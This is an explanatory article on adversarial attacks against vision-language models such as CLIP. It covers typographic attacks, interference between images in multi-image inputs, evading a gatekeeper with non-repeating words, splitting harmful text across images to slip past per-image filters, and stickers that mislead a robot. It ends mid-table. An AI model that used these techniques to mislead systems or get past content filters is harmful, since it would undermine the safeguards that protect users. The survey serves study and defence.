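# Adversarial attacks on multi-image inputs to vision-language models

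## What an attack on a set of images is

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes both images and text as input. Some, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measure how well a piece of text fits an image. Others, including InstructBLIP, GPT, Claude and Gemini, write answers to questions about images. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) lists systems that use CLIP to detect unknown objects on roads, hateful content, fake news and illegal outdoor advertising. Misreading an image has consequences in all of these tasks.

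An adversarial attack on a vision-language model is a deliberate change to its input that makes it behave incorrectly. Most research on these attacks has altered one image at a time, but working systems take in many images, such as a batch of uploads, the pictures on a web page, or the pages of a scanned document. A defender can examine these images as a set and notice a pattern that no single image would show. Many current models also process all the images in a request together, so an attacker can alter one image to change how the model interprets another.

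### How CLIP labels a picture

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks on 400 million images from the internet and the text that went with them. In each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of the other 32,767 texts. As a result, images and text share one space, in which a photograph of an apple lies close to the phrase "a photo of an apple".

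Closeness here means a small angle. If each embedding is an arrow from a common starting point, the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. With only two numbers in each list, an image at (3, 4) and a text at (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24 on top and 5 × 5 = 25 below, so their similarity is 0.96.

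CLIP can sort images into categories without being trained on those categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes out the candidate labels, usually in a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP embeds each sentence and the image. The predicted label is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

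Turning similarities into probabilities takes two more steps. CLIP first multiplies each similarity by a constant, which training sets and Radford and colleagues capped at 100; *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 in its formula. Then comes the softmax function: raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divide each result by the sum of them all. For a photograph of an apple and three labels, with invented similarities, the sums come out like this:

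| Label | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| apple | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| pear | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| iPod | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

Small differences in angle become large differences in probability. A gap of 0.03 between apple and pear becomes a ratio of e³, or about 20 to 1, so an attacker can change the top label without moving an embedding far. The probabilities are also relative to the labels provided, so they would still add up to 100% for a photograph of a bus if the only labels were apple, pear and iPod.

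### Typographic attacks and how to count them

CLIP learned to read a little during training, and words inside a picture affect the label it assigns. A typographic attack exploits this by adding written words (the attack text) to an image (the target image) so that the model misreads what the image shows. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) gives the best-known example, which used an apple and a handwritten note with the word "iPod". CLIP labeled the apple an iPod, and the same method made it label a dog a pizza, as The Decoder reported. An attacker can write the word with pen and paper or type it onto a digital image.

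In the invented example, the note might lower the image's similarity to "apple" from 0.27 to 0.25 and to "pear" from 0.24 to 0.22, while raising its similarity to "iPod" from 0.20 to 0.28. The softmax then gives iPod 95% and apple just under 5%, even though the fruit is still in full view.

Researchers count successes in two ways. A targeted success requires the model to choose the label written on the image, so it must call an apple with an "iPod" note an iPod. An untargeted success is any wrong label, so "pear" would count too. The untargeted rate can never be lower than the targeted one, as long as the attack text differs from the true label. Wang and colleagues give priority to the untargeted rate, arguing that a system that mistakes one road sign for another is dangerous whichever wrong sign it picks. They tested only images that the model had already labelled correctly, so that its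 ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks. The two rates are equal when a question offers only the true label and the attack text as answers, because the only possible error is then the targeted one.

### How several images become one input

CLIP only scores one image against some texts. An answering model writes a reply using a language model, which is a network that continues a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Images must also be converted into tokens before the language model can use them.

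The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the three parts of Alibaba's open model: a vision encoder that turns an image into a grid of features, a small network that merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, and the language model. The visual tokens sit in the language model's context like any other token. Alibaba first trained the encoder of the preceding version, Qwen2.5-VL, with a CLIP-style objective, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

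Visual tokens quickly outnumber text tokens. Anthropic's *Vision*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, counts one token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 1,296 tokens. A model that receives five such images and a one-line question processes about 6,500 tokens, nearly all of them from the images. Most current Claude models accept up to 600 images in one request, and OpenAI accepts up to 1,500.

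Within that sequence, attention updates each token's representation with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 vision models, a mask keeps the images separate inside the vision encoder (*TestHallVQA*, 2026), so tokens from different images first interact in the language model. Special marker tokens show where each image begins and ends. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), removing these markers or replacing them with other tokens lowered performance by about 10 percentage points. Even with the markers in place, tokens from one image still attended to tokens from another.

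A model's answer about one image can include content from another. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model chose the right caption for a picture of yellow tulips shown alone, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" for it when a picture of red roses was added. In another trial, when the researchers replaced a companion picture of blue irises with one of sunflowers, the wrong answer changed to match. Over 500 image pairs, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters could barely distinguish between the correct caption, the other image's caption and the merged one. Larger models also mixed images, to varying degrees.

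Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, added irrelevant images to 9,052 multiple-choice questions that could each be answered from one image. Across three open models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Solid black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the content of the extra images rather than the longer input. Telling the model which image to look at hardly helped. With five extra images, Qwen2.5-VL recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost.

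The researchers eliminated 10% of the failures by cutting attention between images in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL, and 47% by instead stopping the text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images. Much of the irrelevant images' influence therefore passes through the question, whose tokens take in information from every image before the model answers, and less passes directly from one image's tokens to another's.

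Ordinary photographs like these interfere with one another even though nobody designed them to, and an attacker can build on this effect by designing an image to cause interference. Most of the measurements come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The size of the effect in the leading commercial models is less certain because their makers have not published their designs. Anthropic states that Claude analyses the images in a request jointly, and advises developers to put a label such as "Image 1:" before each one.

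Images can also arrive one after another, as a stream. A CLIP classifier processes each image separately, so earlier images don't affect how it labels later ones. But in a conversation with Claude, images from earlier turns remain available in later turns, so images that a user sends over ten messages can end up in one sequence, just as if they had arrived together.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. The US standards agency NIST divides them into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, as SC Media reported. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute anything inside it, including the embeddings of every image and word. This is realistic because many vision-language models are available for anyone to download. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's design or training, and a grey-box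 attacker has partial knowledge.

Papers differ in where they draw the line between grey-box and black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues chose their attack texts with CLIP and tested them on InstructBLIP, which they had not used in preparing the attack. They called this grey-box because InstructBLIP contains a vision encoder much like CLIP's and was trained on overlapping data. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, prepared their attack on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, and called it black-box when they applied it to other models, some of them from the same Mantis family. By the standard of Wang and colleagues, at least part of that work would count as grey-box, so a "black-box" result does not guarantee that the attack carries over to a model of unrelated design.

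### Three kinds of attack, and the gatekeeper

An attacker may have to get past a gatekeeper, Wang and colleagues' term for a person or program that inspects incoming images before the model acts on them. Their gatekeeper can't reject every image that contains text, because about half the images in LAION-2B, a large public dataset for training such models, do. But it can become suspicious when the same word appears in many images.

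This is why the attacker puts a different misleading word on each image. In a non-repeating attack, no attack text appears on more than one image. Wang and colleagues ran the published experiment on this kind of attack, using CLIP and InstructBLIP. The attacker controls every image in the set and decides which word goes on which. The images may arrive as a batch or a stream. Either way, the model labels each one separately, so no image affects how it labels the next. The set matters only to the gatekeeper, who can compare images, and to the attacker, who can use each of the most effective words only once.

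Another kind of attack splits a harmful meaning over several images that each look harmless alone, much as a rebus combines pictures of a bee and a leaf to make "belief". Ishmam and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Broomfield and colleagues divided harmful text among several images of writing. The attacker is usually the user, who chooses the images, their order and the accompanying question. The images have to reach the model together, or at least within one conversation, because the harmful meaning exists only in the combination. For the same reason, a filter that checks images one at a time has nothing harmful to find. Unlike attacks that aim for a wrong label, this one relies on the model to read every image correctly and put the parts together. It succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer or a filter lets harmful material through.

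The remaining kind of attack changes pixels rather than words. The attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice to some of the images, so that the model answers wrongly about the whole set. Ishmam and colleagues limited the change in any colour value to 12 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They used universal perturbations, patterns that cause errors on many different images, because their attacker cannot prepare for a particular picture. That attacker has far less control than the other two. *LAMP* gives the examples of someone who places advertisements on a web page or posts pictures in the comments below it. This person controls the content of a few images, but not the number of other images, their order, or the user's question. The attack depends on the model receiving all the images and the question as one sequence, because the pattern in the altered images has to affect the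 unaltered ones through the language model's attention.

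## Why written words can override what a picture shows

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. Once it was clear that the model was using written words to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research topic, according to the contribution notes in the 2021 paper by Goh and colleagues.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

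A neuron in a network like CLIP produces one number for each image, and researchers can look for the images that make this number high. OpenAI's article *Multimodal Neurons* describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

Such neurons suggest how a word can change a label. Goh and colleagues approximated the score that CLIP gives a label as a weighted sum over the neurons in a late layer. Leaving out the division by the lengths of the two lists of numbers, it looks like this:

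score ≈ w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + ...

A label's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs for the image, n, and the label's text determines the weights, w. As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a dog gives an output of 6 on a dog neuron and 0 on the finance neuron. The label "dog" puts a weight of 1 on the dog neuron only, and "piggy bank" puts a weight of 1 on the finance neuron only, so "dog" wins by 6 to 0. If someone writes dollar signs across the photograph and the finance neuron's output rises to 8, "piggy bank" wins by 8 to 6, even though the dog neuron's output is still 6.

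Goh and colleagues measured the effect by printing attack texts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same eight places. In their example, the model's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. After "pizza" was written over the photograph eight times, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. Across the 1,000 photographs, "trash" produced the label "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. No label contained the word "meow", so that attack must have worked through the word's association with cats.

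These figures come from one early CLIP model and an attack that used eight copies of a word, which is stronger than a single note. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked the effect to the vision encoder's mixing of written and visual concepts, according to *QuISE* (2026). *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reduces the effect by suppressing the encoder components that carry text.

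### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

CLIP probably learned to read because of the captions in its training data. People who post a book cover or an advertisement online often caption it with the same words that appear in the picture. A model can match such an image to its caption by reading alone, without recognising anything else in the image.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions in the LAION-2B dataset repeat words visible in their images. They ran a text-recognition program over nearly 2 billion images and found writing in 54.6% of them. In 61% of the images with writing, at least one of the words also appeared in the caption. Over the whole dataset, about 15% of caption words were visible in the picture, or 30% when the researchers counted near matches to allow for misread letters.

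LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. This made captions that repeat visible text more common, because CLIP gives them high scores. When Lin and colleagues erased the text from images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. Filtering with a model that can read text therefore tends to select data that trains later models to do the same. In CC12M, which was filtered by rules instead of CLIP, only 6% of caption words were visible in the images.

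To test the cause directly, Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million pairs. The models that saw only images with writing became the best at matching written words and the worst at recognising objects. One model design reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet after training on a random selection, but only 7.1% after training on images with writing. The captions mattered more than the writing itself. The model reached 19.3% when every image contained writing but no caption repeated it, compared with 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the picture.

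This is good evidence that captions that repeat the writing in images can teach a model to rely on that writing over the rest of the picture. The evidence is less direct for the original CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't released the image-caption pairs it used and Lin and colleagues had to infer from similar data. When they trained BLIP, a question-answering model, without images that contain writing, it got slightly better at questions about ordinary photographs but worse at questions that required reading, and its score on one reading test fell from 15.4% to 13.7%.

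### Measuring the effect with sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested 99 CLIP-type models and a dozen answering models on an attack that requires only pen and paper. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The dataset, first released in 2025, has 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object and 206 attack texts.

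The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. For the clean version, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving it blank. For the synthetic version, they typed the same word onto the blank note in the colour of the original ink. Only the writing differs, so any loss of accuracy must come from the word and not from the note, the lighting or the background.

Each model had to choose between two labels, the object's name and the attack text. Handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of the CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed notes lowered it by 36. A model that scores below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, picks the attack text more often than the object.

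| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-L-16-384 | 99.66% | 87.25% | 81.65% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.42% | 81.67% | 83.65% |
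| GPT-4o-mini | 99.40% | 84.68% | 87.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

The average drop of 26 points understates the problem for capable models, because the 99 models include more than a dozen that had seen little training data. In Westerhoff and colleagues' full results, these weak models scored only 73% to 91% on the clean photographs. The notes changed their scores by less than two points either way, probably because the models never learned to read well enough to be misled.

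Most researchers type attack text onto existing images because this is much faster than photographing handwritten notes. SCAM can be used to check whether the two methods give similar results. Among CLIP-type models with at least 90% accuracy on clean photographs, the handwritten and typed versions of an image had the same outcome about 85% of the time. When the outcomes differed, usually only the typed version fooled the model. Results from typed text are therefore a fair guide to the effect of handwriting, but they somewhat overstate it for CLIP-type models.

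The visibility of the writing matters too. Accuracy in SCAM fell as the note took up more of the photograph. In earlier tests on answering models, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues varied the size, opacity, colour and position of typed words (*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, 2024). Larger and more opaque words lowered accuracy more, though even letters 6 pixels high lowered it by 11%. Colour and position made much less difference, and the attack worked in every position.

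### What the encoder contributes

In the table, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 loses 59 points, while the SigLIP model loses 12. SigLIP is related to CLIP but has a different training objective, which treats each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. The two models were also trained on different data, and the SigLIP model takes larger images, so the gap can't be attributed to the objective alone.

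When Westerhoff and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, the SigLIP versions averaged 75.8% on the handwritten notes and the CLIP versions 69.0%. Each average covers only two models, and SigLIP led by 12 points among the larger models but by only one point among the smaller ones. SigLIP's training objective may well help, but this is weak evidence for it.

Training data makes a clearer difference. One CLIP design, ViT-B-16, scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes when trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, and 71.2% when trained only on the image-caption pairs in it that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. The drop fits the findings of Lin and colleagues, since a CLIP filter favours captions that repeat visible words. The same design scored 69.2% when trained on LAION-2B, and OpenAI's own version scored 39.7%.

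Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-2B gave higher similarities to written words on a blank background than OpenAI's CLIP did, and concluded that the LAION-2B model was more biased towards text. Yet in SCAM, OpenAI's version of the same design did worse, with 60.8% against 74.7%. Similarities from two separately trained models aren't on a common scale, which may account for part of the conflict. A model could also be good at matching a word shown alone and still give the object more weight when both are present.

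Other features of the design have smaller or less certain effects. Among OpenAI's models, those built as ResNets, an older kind of image network, averaged 35.8%, and the transformers 43.6%. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, and in models trained on LAION-2B, smaller patches generally went with larger losses. This may be because smaller patches make small writing easier to read, but a test of one SigLIP design casts doubt on that explanation. Raising its resolution from 224 to 512 pixels a side also makes writing easier to read, yet its accuracy on the handwritten notes rose from 81.4% to 85.7%. The number of parameters in a CLIP-type model had no noticeable relation to its loss.

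### What the question and the language model contribute

CLIP's encoder can still represent an object when the model labels it wrongly. Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it. CLIP chose wrongly when the only labels were "dog" and "cat", but correctly when they added labels such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it". On 500 ImageNet photographs with a random wrong word, labels of this kind improved the accuracy of a smaller CLIP model by 30% and of a larger one by 58%. The embedding evidently held both the object and the word, but CLIP had to choose between them when the labels were short. This remedy requires whoever writes the labels to know the attack text in advance.

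A model that answers questions has more ways to separate written words from what the picture shows, because its language model works with many visual tokens and a full question. All the LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI vision encoder, which scored 33.9% on the handwritten notes by itself. LLaVA scored about 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. So a better language model can correct many of the errors in the encoder's similarity scores. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the 34-billion-parameter model comes from a different family, and a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%.

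Replacing the encoder didn't help in the one case Westerhoff and colleagues tried. They trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that had scored 74.8% by itself, more than twice the usual encoder's score. The new version scored 45.5% on the photographs with handwritten notes, against 54.7% for the original. It also did worse on the clean photographs, and the notes lowered its score by 44 points, about the same as the original's 42. The researchers used one small language model and did no tuning, so a more careful combination might do better.

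The effect of a misleading word also depends on what the question asks. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on 1,570 images with multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, counts and everyday knowledge. A misleading word lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by an average of 42.3 points and InstructBLIP's by 27.1. LLaVA-1.5 lost the most when naming objects, 62.2 points, and the least on questions about colour, 30.0 points. Wang and colleagues later attacked InstructBLIP with non-repeating words.

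Telling LLaVA-1.5 to focus on the visual aspects of the image reduced its loss to 31.6 points. Asking it to write a detailed visual description before answering reduced the loss to 19.7, and asking for a second, closer description reduced it to 18.2. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that once the model has written "a cat with orange fur", those words are part of its input and compete with the misleading word for attention. This fits the numbers, and their attention maps for individual examples support it.

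A warning alone seems to help much less. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, and the models were misled about as easily as before. Cheng and colleagues got a further improvement by telling the model to ignore written text, but they added this to a request for a description. The two studies used different models and images, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that most of the improvement comes from the description.

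### From a wrong label to a wrong action

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested whether a misleading word could make a household robot pick up the wrong thing. In a simulated home, a simulated robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. As the robot moved, an object detector drew boxes around the things in view, and CLIP compared the contents of each box with the object's name. When the best match had a similarity above 0.28, the robot marked that thing as its goal on a three-dimensional map of the home.

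The attacker placed one sticker naming the goal object where the robot would see it before the real object. In 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong item. This was usually the sticker itself, but in three trials it was a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker. The robot delivered the wrong item in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33, it carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down, a failure that also occurred without the attack. When the sticker had no effect, it was because the robot had a poor view of it.

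A threshold strict enough to exclude the sticker would also have made the robot miss the real goal object. Real goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and the sticker, which carried the goal's name, scored in the same range. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

CLIP judged each view separately, but the map carried a mistake about one view into every later decision. In several trials, the robot marked the sticker early, explored for several seconds, and then returned to pick it up without checking again what it was. A system that receives many images can therefore act on its worst misreading, even if its model never considers two images together.

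The 67.8% rate is weak evidence about household robots in general. Iranmanesh and Liu started with 1,199 trials and kept only those in which the robot, without any attack, either succeeded completely (10) or failed only at the last step (49). They had also added the CLIP component themselves, because the standard version of the robot gets its labels from the object detector, which stickers don't mislead. They defend the change as typical of other robots that use CLIP-type models, and report that they also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation system. The experiment does show that a labeling error caused by written text can carry through to the robot's grasp when nothing in between checks the label.

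### Models released in 2026

Most of these measurements come from older models. CLIP dates from 2021, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP from 2023, and the newest model in SCAM, Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The strongest models in SCAM were much harder to mislead than CLIP, with a loss of under 3 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4. SCAM doesn't cover models released since then, which may have improved further.

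İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related task in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*. They made 300 images in which two texts occupy the same space, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read the outlined text correctly in 99.7% of cases and the shaded text in 96.3%. Six commercial models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text nearly as well in most cases. None of them read the shaded text correctly in more than 1% of the images, even when told in the prompt that it was there and how to look for it.

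The models could read shaded letters. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded text correctly in 94% to 100% of cases. At full size, they had almost always read the sharper text instead. Models might similarly favour crisp writing over the softer shapes of an object, but here both options were text, and no model had to identify an object. How often these models would call a clock a taxi because of a note beside it remains to be measured.

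## Measuring which word will mislead on which image

Each photograph in SCAM carries one unrelated word, so the dataset can't show how much more often a better-chosen word would have worked. Success varied widely by text in Goh and colleagues' 2021 test, where "trash" worked on 95.4% of photographs, "shark" made the model classify 62.2% as great white sharks, and three dollar signs made it classify 36.4% as piggy banks. They found some attack texts by looking for neurons that respond to particular writing, and others, such as "rifle", "radio" and "library", by going through ImageNet's category names and keeping short ones that worked.

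That search was for words that work on almost any picture. An attacker who can use each word only once has a harder problem, because a strong word is wasted on an image where a weaker one would have misled the model. Wang and colleagues approached this by measuring how strong each word is in general, how confident the model is about each image, and how close each word is to each image.

### The three measures

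Wang and colleagues used OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open-source version of CLIP, and 30,940 ImageNet photographs that the model had labelled correctly. Their attack texts were 579 one-word ImageNet labels.

Text effectiveness, which the paper abbreviates to ATE, is the share of images on which an attack text t succeeds:

text effectiveness(t) = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / N

N is the number of images, and each s is 1 if the attack with t succeeds on that image and 0 if it fails. A word that misled the model on 12,376 of the 30,940 photographs would have an effectiveness of 40%.

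Image confidence, or VIPP, is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y before anyone adds text to the image i. It comes straight from the softmax, with cos(i, k) for the cosine similarity between the image and label k:

image confidence(i) = e^(100 × cos(i, y)) / sum over all labels k of e^(100 × cos(i, k))

The invented photograph of an apple has similarities of 0.27 to "apple", 0.24 to "pear" and 0.20 to "iPod", which gives an image confidence of 95.2%.

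Text-image similarity, cos(i, t), is the cosine similarity between the unaltered image i and the attack text t. It is 0.24 for the apple photograph and "pear". Because the unaltered image contains no writing, the similarity measures how well the word already fits the picture, not how well the model can read the word.

The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Trying all 579 words on all 30,940 photographs would require making and classifying about 17.9 million attacked images. Computing every similarity takes 31,519 embeddings, one for each word and one for each photograph, and some multiplication. An attacker can also compute the similarity for a new image without attacking it first, so similarity is the most practical of the three measures for matching words to images.

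### How success varies with each measure

Text effectiveness varied widely among the 579 words. All were ordinary ImageNet labels applied to the same set of photographs, so an attacker who picks labels at random will get many weak ones.

Success fell as image confidence rose. The softmax suggests why. If only two labels have any real chance, a confidence of p means that the correct label leads its rival by ln(p / (1 − p)) / 100 in cosine similarity, where ln is the natural logarithm:

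| Image confidence | Lead over the rival label |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.029 |
| 99% | 0.046 |
| 99.9% | 0.069 |

The attack text has to close this lead, and at 99% the lead is more than ten times as large as at 60%.

In one place, the paper confusingly calls images with high VIPP "difficult-to-classify". These images are difficult to attack, but a high VIPP means that the model finds the correct label easily.

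Researchers had seen similar differences between images in attacks that alter pixels. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) prepared altered images on one vision transformer and tested them on a larger one. With a standard method, an average of 86.0% of attacks carried over for the easiest tenth of images and 52.6% for the hardest tenth. With another method, the figures were 56.9% and 12.3%. A success rate therefore depends partly on which images the researchers selected, so rates from studies that use different images are hard to compare.

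Attack success rose with text-image similarity. Wang and colleagues grouped words into weak, medium and strong by text effectiveness and found the same rise in each group. Without this check, the pattern could have come from strong words that also happened to be similar to many images.

The check doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of image confidence. If a wrong label's similarity to the image is only 0.01 below the correct label's, the softmax can't give the correct label more than 73%. An image with a very similar wrong label therefore tends to have low confidence too, and part of the rise with similarity may be due to the confidence effect. Unlike confidence, similarity also identifies which word to use.

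It also ignores the image's score for its correct label. A similarity of 0.24 to "pear" makes that word much more likely to mislead the model on an apple photograph that scores 0.27 for "apple" than on one that scores 0.32. This omission doesn't affect the ranking of words for a single image, since the correct label's score is the same for all of them, but it matters when an attacker compares image-word pairs from different images, as the matching strategies built on these measures have to do.

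### Why a nearby word needs only a small push

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of similarity geometrically. The labels divide the embedding space into regions, and the model gives an image the label of the region its embedding falls in. Writing a word on the image moves its embedding towards that word. If the word's region borders the one where the image already lies, a short move is enough to cross into it.

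A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that the writing moves the image's embedding by a distance m in the direction of the attack text. The similarity to the attack text then rises by m. The similarity to the correct label rises as well, by m × r, where r is the cosine similarity between the two labels. (The move also changes the length of the image's embedding, but this affects both similarities by the same factor and can't change which is larger.) The attack text draws level when

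m = (similarity to the correct label − similarity to the attack text) / (1 − r)

In the apple example, suppose r is 0.8 for "apple" and "pear" and 0.7 for "apple" and "iPod". Then "pear" needs a push of 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15, and "iPod" needs 0.07 / 0.3 = 0.23. A written word that moves the embedding by 0.2 would succeed if it were "pear" and fail if it were "iPod". Similarity reduces the push that any word needs, so it can help weak words as well as strong ones.

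The closest word isn't always the easiest to use, because writing a near-synonym of the correct label raises the correct label's score almost as fast as its own. If "crab apple" scored 0.26 on the photograph and had an r of 0.95 with "apple", the same formula would give a required push of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20, more than for "pear".

Real attacks are messier because the writing can cover part of the object and can move the embedding in directions unrelated to the word's meaning. The image may also end up in the region of a third label, which counts as an untargeted success but not a targeted one.

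### Related meanings and faults in the embedding

A high similarity can have different causes, as three examples from Wang and colleagues show. They paired a dragonfly with "lycaenid", a kind of small butterfly. Both are winged insects, so the labels are close in meaning and the pictures look somewhat alike. They paired a baseball with "ballplayer". A ball and a person don't look alike, but they appear in the same photographs and captions, and CLIP learned from captions. They paired a pizza with "sidewinder", a kind of rattlesnake. No obvious meaning connects the two, so the embedding seems to have wrongly placed them close together.

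An attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to care whether a word misleads because its meaning is related to the image or because the model has a fault. The difference might matter to someone screening the images, because the name of a butterfly on a picture of a dragonfly could pass for a caption, while the name of a snake on a pizza looks out of place. A word with a related meaning is also more likely to mislead other models, since different models learn from similar captions, whereas a fault may be specific to one model.

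The way image encoders process writing blurs the distinction further. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) tracked how vision-language models represent synonyms, and words that look alike but differ in meaning, from layer to layer. The models distinguished words largely by their written form, and clear differences in meaning emerged only in the final block of layers. A word drawn in an image may therefore affect the label through its spelling as well as its meaning. Text-image similarity can't fully capture this because it uses the text encoder's embedding of the word, and that encoder doesn't process the drawn letters.

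For models that answer questions about images, whether a word misleads also depends on the question. *QuISE* changed the attack texts in 600 images and asked Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision the same questions each time. The models averaged 57.1% accuracy with the original attack texts. Changing only the look of the words, for example by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean images. The comparison somewhat favours meaning, because that group of changes included deleting the text, which also removes its look.

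In a further test on 1,810 images, *QuISE* replaced the attack texts with words that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question, and that either did or didn't fit the picture. Relevance to the question had more influence. When a word was irrelevant to the question, whether it fitted the picture made little difference.

One of the questions asks for the colour of a cloth on a drying rack. The word "laundry" would probably have a high text-image similarity with such a picture, but it isn't a colour, so it gives the model no wrong answer to choose. Similarity is therefore a useful guide mainly among words that could answer the question. Every word in Wang and colleagues' experiment was a possible answer, because the task was to name an object and all the attack texts were ImageNet labels.

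*QuISE* found that accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when words relevant to the question also fitted the picture. It counted a word as fitting if the picture supported it or was consistent with it, and a word that both answers the question and agrees with the picture will often be right, or nearly so. Wang and colleagues found that closer words did more damage, but they measured closeness by cosine similarity, which can be high even when the word is wrong. "Lycaenid", for example, is close to a photograph of a dragonfly in the embedding space.

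### Asking a model for a confusable class

An attacker can also choose words without calculating embeddings. Earlier attacks on CLIP used a randomly chosen category. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) asked a vision-language model to suggest a more misleading one. They used pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food, sorted into fine categories such as breeds or car models. They placed the text in white strips above and below each picture so that it covered none of the picture.

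In one version, LLaVA-1.5 named the category most similar to the true one. In another, the researchers retrieved the most similar category with CLIP, which is close to Wang and colleagues' text-image similarity. They also had GPT-4V propose a category together with a sentence to make it more believable. The table gives the accuracy of four models under each attack, in per cent:

| Attack text | GPT-4V | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | Average |
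| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
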